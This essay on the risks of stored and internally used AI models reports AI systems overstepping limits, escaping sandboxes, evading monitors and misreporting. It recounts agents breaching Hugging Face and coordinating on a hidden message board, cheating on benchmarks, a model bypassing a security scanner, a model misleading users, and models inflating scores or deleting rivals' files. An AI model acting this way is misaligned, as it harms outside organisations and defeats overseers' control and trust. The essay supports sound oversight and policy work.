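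The researchers tried five methods: more attempts, longer attempts, having the model rewrite its own prompt after a failure, having it redesign its own agent software, and fine-tuning it on its own successes. Rewriting the prompt worked best. Only fine-tuning changed the weights. It helped even with only 33 successful runs to train on, but too much of it made the model's answers less varied, so repeated attempts helped less.

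Hacking suits these methods because the attacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked. The attacker also needs to be able to retry. Someone who has copied a program onto their own machine can attack it thousands of times, but a live server may lock them out after a few wrong passwords. The improvement of more than 40% applies to the first case, and even there each extra attempt added less than the one before.

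OpenAI's researchers had a much larger budget when they tried to make gpt-oss dangerous, and they barely improved its hacking ability. Perhaps cheap methods mostly bring out abilities that a model nearly has, and add little beyond that. But the tests also differed a lot in difficulty, so I'm not very confident in that explanation.

Agent software can also make a large difference to a frontier model's performance. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with neutral standard software and 99.9% with special software that competitors couldn't use, according to Elbadil's *جدل GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertised the higher figure. The puzzles are unrelated to weapons, but testing only with the standard software would have underestimated the model's performance on them by about 37 points.

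An old model can be made better at chemistry by training it on newer models' answers. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes an experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers asked successively newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI about harmless chemicals and fine-tuned Llama on the answers. With each newer model as the teacher, the same Llama model did better on the researchers' measure of harmful ability, though the fine-tuning only worked when its subject was close to the one being tested. The result implies that somebody with a stolen copy of Heron could make it better at chemistry every time a company released a better model, without inventing anything.

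There may be a limit to what someone can do with a stored model without changing its weights. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the software around it to his workshop. Better tools let him make more things, but they don't make his hands more dexterous. The researchers assume that every fixed model has such a limit, and they haven't run the experiment that would show how much a model can gain from better software.

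In one experiment, 30 agents built on models from one family attempted 55 programming tasks, and most of the agents failed at the same 23. So a thief who ran a thousand copies of Heron would get an answer sooner, but might not solve a problem that every copy fails at. If he has the weights, though, he can train the model further to solve harder problems.

### The base of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI plans to train a stored model further. In late September 2026 it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model misled users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will investigate the cause and reward the correct behaviour in further training. The Wall Street Journal, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, reported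 that OpenAI hopes to run more reinforcement learning on the same base model and make future generations of GPT-6 from it.

Cancelling the product didn't make the weights useless. OpenAI presumably thinks the base can still produce a better model than the one it gave up on. OpenAI says it aims to improve behaviour, but developers also use reinforcement learning to make base models more capable. A government that stole the base could run its own reinforcement learning and reward whatever it liked. A criminal gang would probably lack the chips and the expertise. In either case, a test of GPT-6.1 Astra would show only what the base could do after one round of post-training.

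On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that, by the company's own figures, the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that it is also OpenAI's first public model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. If GPT-6.2 Astra came from the base of GPT-6.1 Astra, it would be a striking example of what a stored base can yield. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have said whether it did, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) doesn't say either.

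### How long a test result lasts

Suppose testers find in 2026 that Heron can't break into well-defended networks. They have learned only that it can't do so with the prompts, tools and software they used, and somebody may do better with the same weights in 2027. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend treating any measurement of a dangerous ability as a lower bound. A verdict that a model is safe may stop being true at a time nobody can predict.

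A developer's assessment of a model can change within weeks. In early August 2026, OpenAI thought Astra might reach its "Critical" level for hacking. By 1 September, it had concluded that the model did, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* attributes the change to more evidence and testing, not more training.

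Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that companies' safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so companies might not reassess a model when its agent software improves. An archived model is even easier to overlook because nobody is training it. Retesting it on a fixed date, or whenever somebody publishes a much better method, would address this problem.

Between tests, a company can rely on a safety margin, a gap between measured ability and the capability threshold that allows for later gains and for what the tests miss. In 2023 Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. A model could therefore trigger stronger safeguards while failing most of its attempts.

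A developer could set a margin for later gains by converting them into equivalent increases in training computation. Suppose Heron's makers train several smaller versions and find that ten times as much computation adds 20 points to the score on their hacking test, where the threshold is 60. They expect a year of new enhancements to help as much as five times the training computation, which would add 20 × log₁₀(5), or about 14 points. If they test once a year, they should strengthen their safeguards when Heron reaches 46. If they test every six months, they need to allow for only about 7 points and can wait until 53.

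They also need to allow for abilities that today's testers failed to bring out, and testing more often with the same methods won't reduce the allowance needed. Wei and colleagues suggest giving the model more and longer attempts until its score stops rising, and showing that it has stopped.

The least certain number in the example is the fivefold yearly gain, which I took from the typical size of a single enhancement in 2023. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a post co-written by the safety organisation SaferAI, tries to estimate how such gains build up over time, with a lot of acknowledged guesswork. Gains can also come in jumps. Better software added 37 points on ARC-AGI-3, far more than a 14-point margin would have covered.

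Companies don't explain their safety margins very well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 25% for its explanation of how it accounts for post-training enhancements, and asked for details of the enhancements and forecasts behind its "safety buffer". The review adds that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, make such gains easier to scale, because users can often improve the models' performance by paying for more computation.

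A wide margin means the company has to put up with strict security earlier, perhaps for a model that never becomes dangerous. How wide the margin needs to be depends on whether anyone can still act on a later test. If Heron exists only on the company's servers, the company can respond to a bad result next spring by improving its security or deleting the file, so a margin covering the months until then may be enough. If it offers Heron as a service, it can also watch for customers building dangerous enhancements and stop them. But if it publishes the weights, it can only warn people after a bad result, so the margin has to cover every enhancement that anyone will find for as long as people might misuse the model.

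### Five years in storage

To estimate how much this matters, we can use the earlier figure of a 2% yearly chance of theft. The chance that the theft happens in year *t* is 0.02 × 0.98^(*t*−1). The expected harm is this chance times the severity of a theft in that year, summed over the years. The table measures severity in units of the harm from a theft in the first year.

| Year | Chance of theft that year | Severity if flat | Severity if it grows 50% a year | Severity if it halves each year |
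|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.96% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.92% | 1 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.88% | 1 | 3.38 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1.84% | 1 | 5.06 | 0.06 |
| **Expected harm over five years** | | **0.10** | **0.25** | **0.04** |

With the earlier assumptions about Heron, that comes to about $240 million if severity stays flat, $620 million if it grows and $95 million if it halves.

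Whether severity grows or shrinks also affects when the company should delete the file. Deleting Heron after two years removes about 80% of the expected harm if severity grows, but only about 22% if severity halves each year, because most of the danger has passed by then.

The growing case may understate the harm, because it assumes that a thief uses Heron in the year he steals it. He could steal it in the first year and wait for better methods. If every thief waited until the fifth year, the expected harm would be 0.49 instead of 0.25. Most wouldn't, but an early theft of a model that keeps improving is still worse than the table suggests.

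Severity might fall because new models overtake old ones. Enhancements that improve a stored model also work on its successors, often better. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models tend to gain more. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model designed its own improvement process as it went along. The process beat other methods when the model was strong but lost to them when it was middling.

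Newer models can also overtake older ones within months. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Sol, its cheaper everyday model, beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost, less than three months after Astra came out. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) describes a working paper in which Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue that the returns to extra training computation will shrink, so that models made with modest resources will come close to the best. If they are right, a thief with a five-year-old Heron would have little he couldn't get elsewhere. Their argument rests on a mathematical model, though, and the returns might not shrink as it predicts.

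In hacking, the evidence suggests that severity will fall over five years, even though the enhancements clearly work. Free models should catch up with Heron within months, and defenders will be fixing the flaws it would exploit. Some hospitals and small firms won't install the fixes, but by then a criminal could attack them with a free model. Severity may well rise for the first few months, while people are learning to use Heron and nothing free can match it. After that, it seems more likely to halve each year than to grow by 50%.

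Biology is harder to judge. The inexpensive methods that worked on hacking puzzles depend on fast retries, and a failed laboratory experiment can take weeks. But Wallace and colleagues had more success with gpt-oss in biology than in hacking. They think that many harmful abilities depend on combining knowledge, and that training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have improved it further. If biology is like chemistry, a stored model can also be improved whenever a better teacher model comes out. Defences improve slowly, if Amodei is right about vaccines.

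I would therefore assume that severity stays flat in biology, but treat growth as a serious possibility. No study has measured steady growth of close to 50% a year, and the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found little benefit for novices. A stolen Heron is most likely to stay unusually dangerous for years if other developers filter biology out of their open models or hold back the most capable ones.

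## Can a model cause harm during training or internal use?

Stolen weights do harm only when a thief runs them, but the company that made Heron runs it many thousands of times during training. Heron could do damage then without anyone asking it to. Later, when staff use the finished model, an employee could misuse it, or Heron could corrupt the work they give it.

### When a model in training can act

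During pretraining a model only predicts text, so it can hardly affect anything. During reinforcement learning it can do more. To teach Heron to write software, for example, the company has to run Heron's code and check whether it works. It does this in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that is supposed to keep the code away from other systems. Tests of hacking ability use sandboxes too. If a sandbox has a security flaw, Heron's commands can reach real machines, whether or not the company plans to release Heron.

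In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which their models reached systems that should have been out of bounds.

| When | Whose models | Stage | What the models reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and June | OpenAI's | Training | The internet, and a shared service inside OpenAI |
| From April (disclosed 30 July) | Anthropic's | Testing | Three outside organisations |
| 8–19 July | OpenAI's | Testing | Hugging Face, a customer's application at the cloud company Modal, and OpenAI's research systems |
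| Reported to OpenAI on 29 July | OpenAI's, tested by an outside evaluator | Testing | A real website |
| 20 September | OpenAI's | Training | A public chatbot |

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack happened during testing, but the behaviour behind it first appeared in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs begun in May and June on several research models. Many of the agents, which are copies of a model working through tasks on their own, had no permission to use the internet or contact each other. Some found ways to do both. By 4 July their activity had knocked out a shared service that OpenAI's researchers relied on. Agents had been using the service as a message board, but the people handling the outage didn't know this. The security team rebuilt the service, which also wiped the agents' messages, and the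 company resumed its hacking tests.

Agents had a new message board by 8 July. The next day one of them broke into a customer's application running on Modal and kept control of part of that system as a base for later attacks. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took passwords and a limited amount of private data. Some copied private test data to a public page on the site. Others then returned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI's security alarms flagged the activity only on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

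Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. METR, which investigated independently, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages and about 700 taking part in the attack.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI telling them to. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. But some had read the benchmark's public scoring rules, which also require using the intended method, and agents kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that rule. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the method,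 so the attack didn't raise their scores.

Training may have made this behaviour more likely. In a run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and OpenAI found that the training had reinforced this.

OpenAI calls the main model Internal Model 1 and never intended to release it, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have applied to it. This supports the too-late objection more strongly than the attack does, which came from a test.

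The test caused harm partly because OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than it puts on its public products. OpenAI later found that a model's rate of attempts to break into surrounding systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model uses ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. But a company also needs to test with the safeguards off, because someone who stole the model would remove them. METR's advice to test for dangerous abilities earlier is still sensible, but each such test needs a sandbox that can contain a model with the abilities the testers are looking for.

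OpenAI could have caught the problem sooner. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. It also had monitoring software that reads models' written reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because the company has since tuned its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

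Some agents found the message board but refused to join in, and in their reasoning they described the hacking as unethical. This is mildly reassuring about those agents, but it didn't protect Hugging Face, because several hundred others carried on.

### Mistakes in setting up tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations. The breaches happened during tests that the company had set up wrongly, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

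In another case, which involved no evasion, a model broke into a real website during a test, according to OpenAI. Irregular, an outside firm that tests OpenAI's models, had told the models to find hidden information in a simulated network and said they had no internet access. But somebody had left the test environment connected, and the fictional target happened to share its name with the real website.

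A careful engineer could have prevented that by checking the connection before starting. The July attack is more worrying because OpenAI's agents got around restrictions meant to keep them offline. But it makes little difference to a website's owner whether the model escaped from a test or the testers accidentally let it out.

### The September run and the pause

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got round the company's restrictions on internet access. It had been trying to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post, but its search tool returned unrelated results. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), it sent a test question to a public chatbot, which answered that the capital of France is Paris. It then sent 18 more questions, of which 14 contained clues from the task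 and four asked for ways to access the web.

The direct harm was tiny, since the clues came from a public post. The response was less reassuring, because OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it continued after monitoring raised an alert. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped automatically, and they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

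OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It explained that in its safety case, the argument for why the run was acceptably safe, it had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. It also said it would not resume training that model, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour".

That remark points to a limit of reinforcement learning as a safeguard. The program can penalise an act only after the model has tried it. Inside a sandbox the attempt does no harm, and the penalty teaches the model to stop. If the act reaches the outside world, the penalty comes too late to protect the people affected.

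OpenAI's own report dates the September incident to 20 September. Singh, writing for Reuters, gives 2 September, which is almost certainly a slip. A later OpenAI statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, says that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which also puts the start of the pause on 20 September.

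This was OpenAI's second pause in two months. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and on 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The company now requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in reinforcement learning or tests, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computation used by the monitored work. For a large developer that is a lot of chips, so there will be some temptation to monitor less.

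OpenAI restarted frontier-model training on 1 October with internet access barred. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents try to break out of the restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI uses, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and reported some of them to the software's makers. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them.

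The evidence that these repairs were enough comes mostly from OpenAI. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in 2026, which found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The ban on internet access is sensible, but it depends on the sandbox that enforces it, and the July agents weren't supposed to have internet access either.

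### Did any model copy its own weights?

OpenAI mentions no copying of model weights in its published accounts of the July and September incidents. The July agents took passwords, a security key and test data. OpenAI quarantined Internal Model 1's weights afterwards and says it is tightening access to weights generally. Nothing reported about Anthropic's cases suggests that a model copied itself either.

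The July agents did have some of what a model would need for this. They had internet access for more than a week before anyone stopped them, and by the end they controlled a research cluster. At the earlier example's 100 megabits a second, eight days would be enough to send out about eight copies of Heron.

That calculation assumes the agents could have read the weights, and OpenAI doesn't say the cluster held any. It also assumes a fast, unrestricted connection. The escaped copy would have needed at least one large server to run on, and somebody to pay for that server or fail to notice its use. So the July incident is some evidence that a model could get out of a company's sandbox, but not that it could set itself up elsewhere.

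### An experiment on small models

The companies' disclosures don't show how common such behaviour is, because they cover only the cases that a company noticed and chose to publish. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried to measure it in a controlled setting in *The Missing Half*, published in February 2026, before any of these incidents. They used models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, and Heron would be about 70 times the size of the largest.

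The researchers gave each model ordinary programming problems, ran its code, and rewarded it when the code worked. They varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each problem. They wrote 108 of these by hand. In 36 they told the model outright to do something harmful, in another 36 they hinted at it, and in the rest they gave only background information.

In one of the paper's examples, the system prompt describes a developer, Bob, who complains that another team's new model will make all his achievements worthless, and gives the location of that model's file. The model given this prompt solves its programming problem normally but slips in a command that deletes the file. The reward depended only on solving the problem, so deleting the file did not increase it. This differs from reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to collect the reward without doing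 the task properly.

The researchers looked for ten kinds of harm, such as altering recorded scores, deleting checkpoints, filling up disks and sending private data to an outside server. With only background information, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 74.4% on average, while the other seven models scored between 3.3% and 29.2%. Llama's score is therefore an outlier and a poor summary of the results.

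The percentages also sound worse than they are because a system prompt counts as a failure if the model writes harmful code even once during training. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful on average, a run of 10,000 answers has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999^10,000) of containing at least one harmful answer. Still, counting this way makes sense for harms that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

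Each kind of harm had only three or four system prompts at each level, so one prompt could move a model's score for that harm by 25 or 33 percentage points. The researchers ran most models three times but ran the reasoning models, which needed about 750 hours of chip time, only once. With background information, a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering scored 5.8%, compared with 21.7% without reasoning. Reasoning may help small models avoid harmful acts, but a single run is weak evidence.

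The researchers found harmful behaviour both when they left the background information in files for the model to find and when they taught it to the model during pretraining. This partly answers the objection that no company would put Bob's complaint into a training prompt. They also trained several models side by side and told them that only the most accurate would continue. In their example, the two models that were behind inflated their own recorded scores, and the leader lowered a rival's.

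The study is therefore decent evidence that a model can write destructive code in training even when nobody rewards it. It is weak evidence of how much damage would follow, because a 4-billion-parameter model in a well-built sandbox can't do much. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence about damage, but it comes from one company's models. Neither gives a rate that Heron's makers could use in a risk calculation.

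### Employees with an unreleased model

Once the company starts using Heron, the danger can come from the people who use it. Delaney and colleagues have written a template for the reports on internal use that laws in California and New York call for. They treat the model's own misbehaviour and threats from insiders separately, and ask about means, motive and opportunity for each.

An insider's means of causing harm depend on how much more Heron can do than publicly available models. Developers can look for motive through vetting and records of past security violations. Opportunity depends on who can access which versions and whether anyone checks the logs.

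Releasing a model gives far more people the opportunity to do harm with it. If 1,000 employees can use Heron and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of trying to do serious harm with it, the chance that at least one tries is about 9.5% over a year and about 1.1% over six weeks of internal use. If the company released Heron to a million customers with the same odds, about 100 of them would try each year.

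An employee's attempt to misuse Heron may be more likely to succeed than a customer's. Customers face refusals and filters, while some staff can use the helpful-only versions, which have neither. Staff may also make the attempt before the company has finished finding out what Heron can do. However, the company knows who its employees are, and their requests run on its own servers.

Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier for outside hackers to steal than one that serves the public. They are more concerned about an insider who works with a foreign government or a criminal group. The insider might copy the weights or use the model to find weak points in the company's security.

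None of the 2026 incidents described above involved a malicious employee, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Concern about insider misuse of unreleased models is therefore based mostly on reasoning and on other kinds of insider crime, such as Ding's theft from Google.

### Sabotage and the next model

Heron could also cause damage by itself while doing legitimate work. Companies use their newest models to write and review code, watch for intruders and run experiments, so these models often have access to training systems, safety tests and security controls. Delaney and colleagues worry that a misaligned model, or a rogue employee using one, could tamper with the next model by corrupting the training data, the code, or the automated graders that decide which answers earn a reward. The damage could compound from one generation to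 the next and be hard to detect.

Suppose Heron writes the safety tests for its successor, Heron 2, and leaves out the cases that Heron 2 would fail. The company can switch Heron off, but Heron 2 will still have passed tests that were too easy. Somebody has to notice the missing cases, and the people best placed to do so may have handed the checking to Heron as well.

There seems to be no public evidence yet of a model successfully sabotaging its successor, but there are smaller signs of trouble in ordinary work. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model that could work on tasks for a long time, after incidents in which it got round the company's controls. In one, the model wrote, both in comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was acting to get round a security scanner. IT Brief New Zealand reported that in another, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission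 to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out.

OpenAI rebuilt the safeguards and then let some staff use the model again. Several weeks later it said it had seen no further serious attempts to get round them. The company argues that introducing the model gradually let it find and fix the gaps before more people had access. This fits Barak's view that people will learn from small failures before large ones become possible. Staff would have learned much less, though, if this model had not announced what it was doing.

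Internal use will probably matter more as models do more of the work of building models. At OpenAI, agents' success rates on research tasks generally rose between January and July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and agents rarely did high-level planning. People step in often enough that a clumsy sabotage attempt would have a fair chance of being seen, but that chance falls as they step in less.

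The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents also rose, from almost nothing in February to around $150 in June and about $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, staff used Astra for about five weeks before its release on 3 September. Spending is a rough measure of work done, because a researcher who runs ten agents on the same problem and keeps one answer spends ten times as much without getting ten times as much done.

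Outsiders have begun to examine models at this stage, and METR's May 2026 assessment covered internal models at four companies. METR also estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, the six weeks for which Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before the announcement would have brought as much progress as 12 weeks at the earlier pace. A company's private model can therefore be further ahead of anything the public has seen than its short period of internal use would suggest. Faster improvement also leaves people less time to check each model before its successor arrives, though it doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

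A company might also keep its best models to itself. Delaney and colleagues think companies may become reluctant to sell a model that speeds up AI research, since their rivals would benefit. Anthropic also had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, though its reason was the model's hacking ability. If Heron never goes on sale, no pre-release test will ever be due, and internal use could go on for years.

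### Which of these harms can a company undo?

Switching a model off prevents further damage but doesn't undo what it has already done. After OpenAI shut down its agents in July, Hugging Face still had to deal with stolen passwords and exposed data. It could replace the passwords, but it couldn't recall private data that somebody might already have downloaded from the public page. Leaked weights can't be recalled either, though a set of test answers is much less dangerous.

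Some effects can remain dangerous after the run that produced them has ended. An agent's foothold at Modal, or the package that ran on 15 systems, could do harm until somebody found and removed it, which can take a long time. OpenAI began a review after the July attack, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was still uncovering more.

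None of the known incidents passed a point of no return. The clearest way for a model to pass one would be to copy its weights to a machine the company doesn't control and keep running there. Stopping the training run would no longer stop the model, and the company would be in the same position as if someone had stolen the weights. The risk of this harm depends heavily on whether the company secured the weights before training began.

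Harm from internal use is a weaker reason to call training irreversible, because using a model is a separate, later decision. A company that has trained Heron can keep it in storage, restrict it to a few tasks, or withdraw it if problems appear, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. Withdrawal gets harder as staff come to rely on the model, particularly if competitors are using theirs to work faster, but the company can still choose to do it.

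A company can't keep a model from acting during reinforcement learning, because the model has to act in order to learn. But the company can still seal the sandbox, switch off the internet connection, or stop the run. All three measures worked at least partly for OpenAI in September, when the damage was limited to 19 questions sent to a chatbot.

Sabotage is the hardest of these harms to undo. If Heron has corrupted Heron 2, the company can go back to an earlier checkpoint and train again, but only if it knows when the tampering began and has kept a checkpoint from before then. Each checkpoint it keeps is also another file that could be stolen.

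## Can testing partly trained models give warning in time?

METR's version of the too-late objection assumes that testers look for danger after the weights exist, when somebody can already copy them. The main reply is that a dangerous ability can develop gradually. A company can test Heron's checkpoints during training, watch its hacking ability rise, and stop before it reaches the threshold. If this works, the company never holds weights that a thief could do much harm with.

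### From checkpoint to decision

Suppose that Heron's pretraining takes 30 days, and its makers test it after 3.75, 7.5 and 15 days. Each test starts with a saved checkpoint. A raw checkpoint can only continue text, so if a tester asks it to find the flaw in a program, it may reply with more questions of the same sort. The testers therefore give a copy of the checkpoint a short version of the post-training that the finished model will get, connect it to the tools a hacker would use, and run the hacking test.

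In the earlier example, the threshold was a score of 60, but the company had to strengthen its safeguards at 46 to leave a margin for later improvements. Ten times as much training computation added 20 points, or about six points per doubling, so Heron might score 28, 34 and 40 on its three tests. Day 30 is one more doubling away, so the testers can predict a score of 46 for that day.

On day 15, the company knows that it will probably reach its limit on the last day. It can stop, pause the run until its security is better, or carry on and test more often. This is an advantage over testing only the finished model, when the company would have to decide whether to delete something that had already cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

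The prediction assumes that Heron will keep gaining about six points per doubling, and that the short version of post-training brings out most of what the full version would. Either assumption could be wrong.

### How often to test

Developers have scheduled tests by effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted upward for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, a run that uses it has twice the effective compute of an older run that used the same amount of computation. A schedule in days would mean little, because a company with twice as many chips can do the same training in half the time.

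OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a safety policy published in draft in December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute during a run. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods.

These steps can leave long gaps at the end of a run. If Heron trains at a constant speed, its effective compute doubles between day 15 and day 30. A company that tests at every doubling may do its last test before the end on day 15, and then train for 15 days untested. With fourfold steps the last test may come on day 7.5, which leaves 22.5 days. For a run of *T* days with a test each time effective compute grows by a factor *k*, the longest possible gap is

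*T* × (1 − 1/*k*)

| Effective compute grows by a factor of | Last test before the end | Longest untested stretch | Tests between day 1 and the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Day 7.5 | 22.5 days | 2 |
| 2 | Day 15 | 15 days | 4 |
| 1.25 | Day 24 | 6 days | 15 |
| 1.1 | Day 27.3 | 2.7 days | 35 |

Shorter gaps between tests require a lot more testing, most of it early in the run, when Heron can hardly do anything. A sensible company would skip most of those early tests and add a few in the last week.

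To allow for this gap, Anthropic designed its tests to trigger at a lower level of ability than the one it worried about. It aimed for a buffer of about six times the effective compute, larger than the fourfold step between tests. Suppose Heron falls just short of the trigger on day 7.5. By day 30 it has four times the effective compute, but it would not reach the worrying level until about day 45, at six times. The company could even keep training for a while as it tested. The scheme works well as long as ability rises predictably with compute.

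Testing also takes time. OpenAI's assessment of Astra's hacking ability took more than three weeks. If Heron's testers need ten days and training continues in the meantime, they find out on day 25 what Heron could do on day 15.

Neither company kept these fixed steps. In October 2024 Anthropic switched to a full assessment whenever a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or had six months of fine-tuning and other improvements. Its February 2026 policy relies on periodic risk reports. OpenAI's April 2025 framework calls for tests of models the company plans to release, and of internal agents that are a substantial advance on earlier ones, but it sets no compute interval. The evidence on reinforcement learning gives good reasons to stop scheduling tests by compute, but a compute interval did limit how long a run could go untested.

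### Abilities that arrive quickly

A straight-line forecast fails if an ability appears suddenly. The best-documented case is the induction head, a small mechanism inside a network that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and copies what came after it. If a story has mentioned "Inspector Okonkwo" once, an induction head helps the model predict "Okonkwo" the next time "Inspector" appears.

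*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) examined checkpoints from 34 language models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a short window early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones.

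That whole window is one doubling. A company testing at fourfold steps might see no sign of the ability in one test and find it complete in the next. If Heron trained on 20 trillion tokens in its 30 days and the change came at the same point, the change would take about five minutes. But this is a very simple ability that appears near the start of training, when the model is useless to a thief. Breaking into a network requires many skills, which may not all arrive together.

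*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google (2022), collects examples of larger jumps. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored about as well as guessing until they passed a certain size, and then scores rose sharply. This was alarming for anyone hoping to forecast abilities, because the small models' scores gave no hint of the jump.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. They found that the jumps mostly appear under all-or-nothing scoring, where an answer with one wrong digit counts the same as nonsense. When they gave partial credit to the same models' answers, the scores rose smoothly.

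Simple arithmetic reproduces the effect. Suppose a break-in needs 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and Heron gets steadily better at individual steps.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that all 20 succeed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A tester who counts only complete break-ins sees almost no successes until the success rate suddenly jumps. Counting completed steps shows steady progress, which the tester can use to work out when the jump will come. Real attacks are messier, since a model can recover from a mistake or try another route, but testers should still score the parts of a task as well as the whole.

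The word "mirage" can mislead, though. What matters to hospitals is whether an attack succeeds, not how close it came, so the sudden rise in complete break-ins still matters to them. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that this rise may be predictable if testers measure the right steps.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that some jumps in ability remain even with smooth scoring. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they trained their own models and kept many checkpoints. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the model's prediction error in pretraining (its loss) fell below a certain value, and then improved. So some abilities do seem to have a threshold. A developer can track the loss easily, but it also has to find the threshold, and nobody has measured that for a dangerous ability that no model has yet shown.

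### What a checkpoint doesn't show

Tests of pretraining checkpoints can badly understate what the finished model will be able to do. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a base model that was trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. The model's success rate on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

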